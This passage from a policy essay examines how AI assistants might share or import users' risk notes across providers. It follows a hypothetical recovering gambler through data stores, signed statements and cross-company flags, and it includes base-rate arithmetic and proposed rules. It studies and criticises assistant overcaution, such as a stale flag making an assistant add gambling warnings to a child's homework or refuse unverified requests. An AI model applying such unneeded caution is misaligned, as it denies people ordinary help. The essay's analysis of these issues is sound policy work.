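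Vetting is also one of the organization's five principles for AI portability. The others are downloads and direct transfers in a documented format, a scope limited to personal data, open standards with reciprocal transfers, and no unduly restrictive terms for connecting services. The Data Transfer Initiative suggests that shared formats may matter less for AI, because a model can perhaps work out any format it receives. That is plausible for recipes, but a new model that received "relapse risk: 640" would have to guess what the number means, and a confident wrong guess would be worse than an error message.

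None of the registry's criteria cover how a company's model answers. A company could pass the security audit and run a model that ignores medical conditions, as most models did in Kim and colleagues' tests. For safety adaptations, the registry would need another check, perhaps a short test of whether the model's answers are safer with a note than without one.

A direct transfer makes corrections easier, since the old provider disclosed the data to a known recipient and would probably have to pass on later changes. But under the EU's 2017 guidelines, the old provider isn't responsible for what the recipient does with the data.

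### A store that assistants query

The profile could also stay in one place while assistants read small parts of it. In *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, Shah, South and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for this, the Human Context Protocol. Users choose what each AI system can read, and they can withdraw access later. Its server has three tools, which define the format of a user's preferences, search them and update them. Shah and colleagues have a working prototype, but a full reference implementation is still a goal, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol*.

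A fuller design appears in Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop that Stanford's institute for human-centered AI organized with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud company. Suppose Colin asks an assistant to plan next month's budget:

1. The assistant sends the store a request, with a token showing what Colin has allowed it to read.
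2. A policy service checks the token and blocks everything outside the permitted categories.
3. A "context router" picks the entries that the task requires and removes unrelated details.
4. The store adds a line to a permanent log of which assistant read what, and when.

Each entry has a date, a source, a category and a confidence level. The store separates what the user declared from what a model inferred, and the user can see and correct both. Colin would therefore see the payday pattern, labeled as a guess, probably for the first time.

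The router is the weak point for safety. If Colin's debt is filed under finance and his addiction under health, an assistant with access only to finance would learn that he owes £6,000 but not why. The router also has to decide what is relevant before the answer is written. The assistant could instead send its draft answer to the store, which would reply with a short instruction such as "mention the self-exclusion scheme". This would reveal less of the profile to the assistant, but the store would see everything Colin asks.

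It is also unclear how much control the user would have. Earlier personal data stores struggled partly because people had to host them themselves, but if a company hosts the store, the company also has a copy of the data. Most current memory systems send personal data to outside models for filtering and summarizing, whereas Stanford HAI would prefer this to happen on the user's device. A user who withdraws access to an entry stops an assistant from reading it again, but the assistant may already have copied it into its own memory. The workshop did not settle how a withdrawal should spread between services or who is liable for errors.

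Providers also have to agree to let their assistants use the store, and the large ones have little reason to. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) recommends a standard way for AI apps to share memory, with security rules like those for open banking. If outside memory services don't catch on, it suggests treating a company's requirement that customers use its own memory system as illegal tying.

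### Signed statements

A signed statement, such as Yoti's proof that someone is over 18, reveals much less than a profile. Colin's self-exclusion scheme could sign the statement "excluded from betting until 1 March 2028", and he could show this to the new assistant without mentioning his sister, his debts or his worst nights. The scheme set the end date, can verify the statement, and could publish a list of statements it has withdrawn.

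This works only for facts that an institution can confirm, and none can confirm the payday pattern. A signature also makes a leaked statement more useful to a dishonest lender, who could then be sure that Colin has a gambling problem.

### Flags that companies share without asking

Companies could also warn each other about users without the users' consent. They already do so in Lantern, a program against online child sexual abuse run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group. It launched in August 2023 after a two-year pilot. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2024 Transparency Report* explains that a single company sees only a fragment of the harm, so offenders who use several services can avoid detection.

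When a company in Lantern, a program for sharing child-safety signals, finds abuse, it acts on its own platform and can then share a signal with other members. The signal might be a digital fingerprint of an illegal image, a web address, a codeword, or a report that an account keeps contacting children. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* explains that recipients must investigate under their own rules before they act, and that Lantern doesn't support automatic enforcement. Thirty-five companies take part, including OpenAI. Financial companies can receive signals but not send them.

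From 2023 to 2025, companies shared 2,047,982 signals and took 353,806 enforcement actions, 164,575 of them against accounts. Nearly half of the signals date from 2025, but the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* lists only 31,504 account actions for that year, about a fifth of the total. Some signals lead to several actions and others to none, so the drop doesn't show that the signals got worse. The totals also don't show how many actions were mistaken.

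The case for a similar scheme between AI providers is strongest for threats to other people. If one assistant refuses to help a user plan an attack, the user can open another within a minute. Sharing flags is also the only design that still works when someone switches providers to escape an assistant's caution.

But Lantern deals with illegal material and violations of platform rules, and a second company can often check the evidence itself, for example by comparing an image's fingerprint. An "at risk of suicide" flag is a prediction about someone who has done nothing wrong, and the second company can't check it without reading the conversations. The flag is also health data. The GDPR lets companies process such data without consent to save a life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Companies would also have to match accounts, presumably by e-mail address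 or phone number, so a person could avoid the flag by using a new address. People who knew about the scheme might stop confiding in assistants.

Governments could be interested in such a list too. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, considers transparency an important safeguard but warns that it could attract governments that want to force companies to share user information. A list of people thought to be suicidal or violent would presumably attract more such governments.

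| Design | Who can read the profile | Who can alter it | How a correction or deletion spreads | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions | The new provider | The user, by answering again | One copy to change | The new provider |
| File the user carries | The user, the new provider and anyone who gets the file | The same people | The user has to repeat it for every copy | The new provider for its answers; for the file, nobody clearly |
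| Direct transfer | Both providers | Each provider, in its own copy | The old provider probably has to notify the new one | Each provider for its own handling |
| Store that assistants query | The user, the store's host and, in part, the assistants | The user, and assistants with permission | The user changes it once, but assistants may keep copies | Not settled |
| Signed statement | Whoever the user shows it to | Only the issuer | The issuer withdraws it | The issuer for the fact, the provider for its use |
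| Shared flags | Every company that receives them | The companies | Only if the companies pass it on | Each company for its own actions |

Users have less control in practice than the table suggests. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) says that users typically can't tell who may read their conversations or under what safeguards. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that deleting a memory can also have unpredictable results.

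### What a flag is worth after it spreads

Suppose 1% of users are at acute risk, and a provider's flag catches 90% of them but also wrongly marks 5% of everyone else. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The share of flagged users who are really at risk is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.0090}{0.0585} \approx 15\%$$

Among 100,000 users, the provider flags 900 people who are at risk and 4,950 who aren't, so about 15% of flagged users are at risk. Whether that is enough depends on what the assistant does with the flag. If a gentler answer does nine times as much good when someone needs it as harm when they don't, the earlier threshold $c/(b+c)$ is 10%, and the flag justifies a gentler answer. If a needless refusal does as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold is 50%, and 15% is well below what would justify refusing.

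Now suppose the provider sends every flag to five other companies, which receive 24,750 wrong records between them. Some may pass the flags on, and a system that gets the same flag from two companies could count it as two separate warnings. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is at risk by $0.90/0.05 = 18$, so a second independent flag would raise the probability from 15% to 77%, while a copy of the first would leave it at 15%.

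The flag also becomes less informative as people recover. Suppose the difference between flagged users' risk and the average user's risk halves every three months. After $t$ months, the share of flagged users at acute risk is

$$p(t) = 1\% + 14.4\% \times 2^{-t/3}$$

| Age of the flag | Share of flagged users at acute risk |
|---|---|
| New | 15.4% |
| 3 months | 8.2% |
| 6 months | 4.6% |
| 1 year | 1.9% |
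| 2 years | 1.1% |

After a little over two months, the flag no longer justifies even the gentler answer, and after two years a flagged user is hardly more likely to be at risk than anyone else. But without an expiry date, all five companies still have a record that looks the same as on the first day. (For suicide, the decline would probably be slower and stop at a higher level, because a past crisis can raise a person's risk for years.)

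Wrong flags also accumulate. If the provider checked everyone four times a year, and each check wrongly flagged a random 5% of the people who were never at risk, 46% of them ($1 - 0.95^{12}$) would be flagged at least once within three years. The real figure would be lower because the same people would tend to trigger the flag repeatedly, but without expiry dates, the share of people carrying a wrong flag could only go up.

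### Rules for imported notes

The obvious remedy is an expiry date. Some providers keep their safety records for much longer than two months. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* describes a case in which a provider may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety-classifier scores for seven. For the last five of those years, nobody could check the scores against the conversations. But some dangers last, and an eating disorder can return after years. When a note expires, the assistant could stop acting on it and ask the user once, at a suitable moment, whether it still applies. Estimates could expire within weeks, while a fact with its own end date, such as a self-exclusion, would last until that date. Change-tracking keys could mark some notes as outdated sooner, if the records behind those notes are still available.

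With visible provenance, each entry shows who wrote it and when, the evidence for it and the company it came from. This lets a system recognize two copies of the same flag. It would also help users judge the many entries that an assistant saved without being asked. Attribution Shield, which Dash and colleagues propose, acts earlier. It warns users when a message could lead to a sensitive inference and suggests another wording. This protects privacy, but replacing "I relapsed" with something vaguer makes it harder for the assistant to help.

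An entry with a provenance label can still be wrong. Stanford HAI's sample vaccination record is marked "confirmed" and was last updated in February 2026, yet it lists a flu shot from October 2026. This is presumably a typo, but a real system could copy a similar mistake along with the "confirmed" label. Provenance can also reveal too much, since a link to what Colin wrote on his worst night is more intimate than the note itself. The new provider may need only the author and date, while access to the quotations could be limited to the user or, when others are in danger, an independent reviewer.

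A right to contest would let users challenge what a profile contains, but people in real danger could use it to remove a correct warning. A prediction is also hard to disprove, though the facts behind it are easier to settle. Colin can explain if the old system mistook his nephew's online poker for his own, and the provider can then reassess him without the disputed entry, which it shouldn't pass on in the meantime. He should have to object only once. If five companies each independently correct their records 80% of the time, all five do so in only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of cases. Providers should pass the correction on as a separate record, since penicillin allergy labels sometimes came back after a test had disproved them.

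The fourth rule would allow companies to use imported risk notes only for safety, not for advertising, pricing or sales. Stanford HAI argues that such limits must be enforceable and not depend on each company's goodwill. Enforcement is difficult once a note is in the prompt, because the note can influence which loan the assistant recommends, and an access log shows only that the assistant read it. An auditor could look for this influence with matched requests, a method Jiang, Li and colleagues used with sales assistants. The auditor would send the same question with and without the note and compare the offers.

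The harder problem is that "safety" is a broad term. A flag at OpenAI can lead to a ban or a police report, and a company could call either one a safety measure, so the rule would have to list the permitted uses. It might let imported notes change answers, but allow them to trigger action against an account only if the new provider finds evidence in its own conversations with the user. Lantern similarly requires each company to investigate for itself.

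Finally, imports could be allowed to add caution but never to remove a safeguard. If $s_0$ is the level of caution the new provider applies to a stranger, and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the levels that the imported notes call for, the assistant would use

$$s = \max(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

An attacker then gains nothing by inventing a note, and if Colin deletes his, he is treated like any other new user. But the most alarming note always sets the level, even if it is the least reliable, and each additional note can only raise the maximum. Harmful notes can also look like caution, such as a violent partner's claim that a woman "tends to exaggerate". If read too strictly, the rule would also forbid importing corrections, because they lower the level. Corrections should therefore be able to cancel imported notes, but never lower the level below $s_0$.

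The rule also needs to limit how much caution an import can add, since Yildirim's results show that extra caution can do harm. Unverified imports might be allowed to change the tone of an answer or add a question or warning, but not to cause a refusal. The provider would have to test the resulting answers, because a note meant to add caution could reduce it, as memories did in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

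### Colin under two designs

Suppose Colin's old provider shares the flag "gambling: high risk" with five other companies, with no expiry date and without telling him. On his first payday with the new assistant, he asks how to spend a £500 bonus. The assistant avoids suggesting anything that looks like a bet and mentions a helpline. A week later, it adds a gambling warning to his daughter's probability homework. The flag doesn't record that payday matters or that he never wants to see football odds.

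If he uses a store that follows the rules above, he sees the payday pattern before any assistant does, recognizes it and confirms it. When he asks about the bonus, the assistant gets that entry and suggests moving £400 to his sister the same day. The router should send nothing for the homework. Two years later, he has recovered, the pattern has expired and he has told the assistant that it no longer applies, whereas under the other design five companies still list him as high risk.

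The difference is greater if Colin never gambled and the old system confused him with his nephew. He would find the entry in the store and reject it, but he might never learn about the shared flag or why assistants keep steering him away from ordinary questions about money.

But suppose he did gamble, and at one in the morning he wants to start again. He can withdraw the assistant's access to his store in a few seconds, then ask for a casino with a generous bonus. Unless the assistant has kept a copy of his notes, it will answer him as it would a stranger. While he was well, he could have prevented this by setting a three-day delay on any such change. If he didn't, the shared flag might protect him that night when his own store wouldn't.
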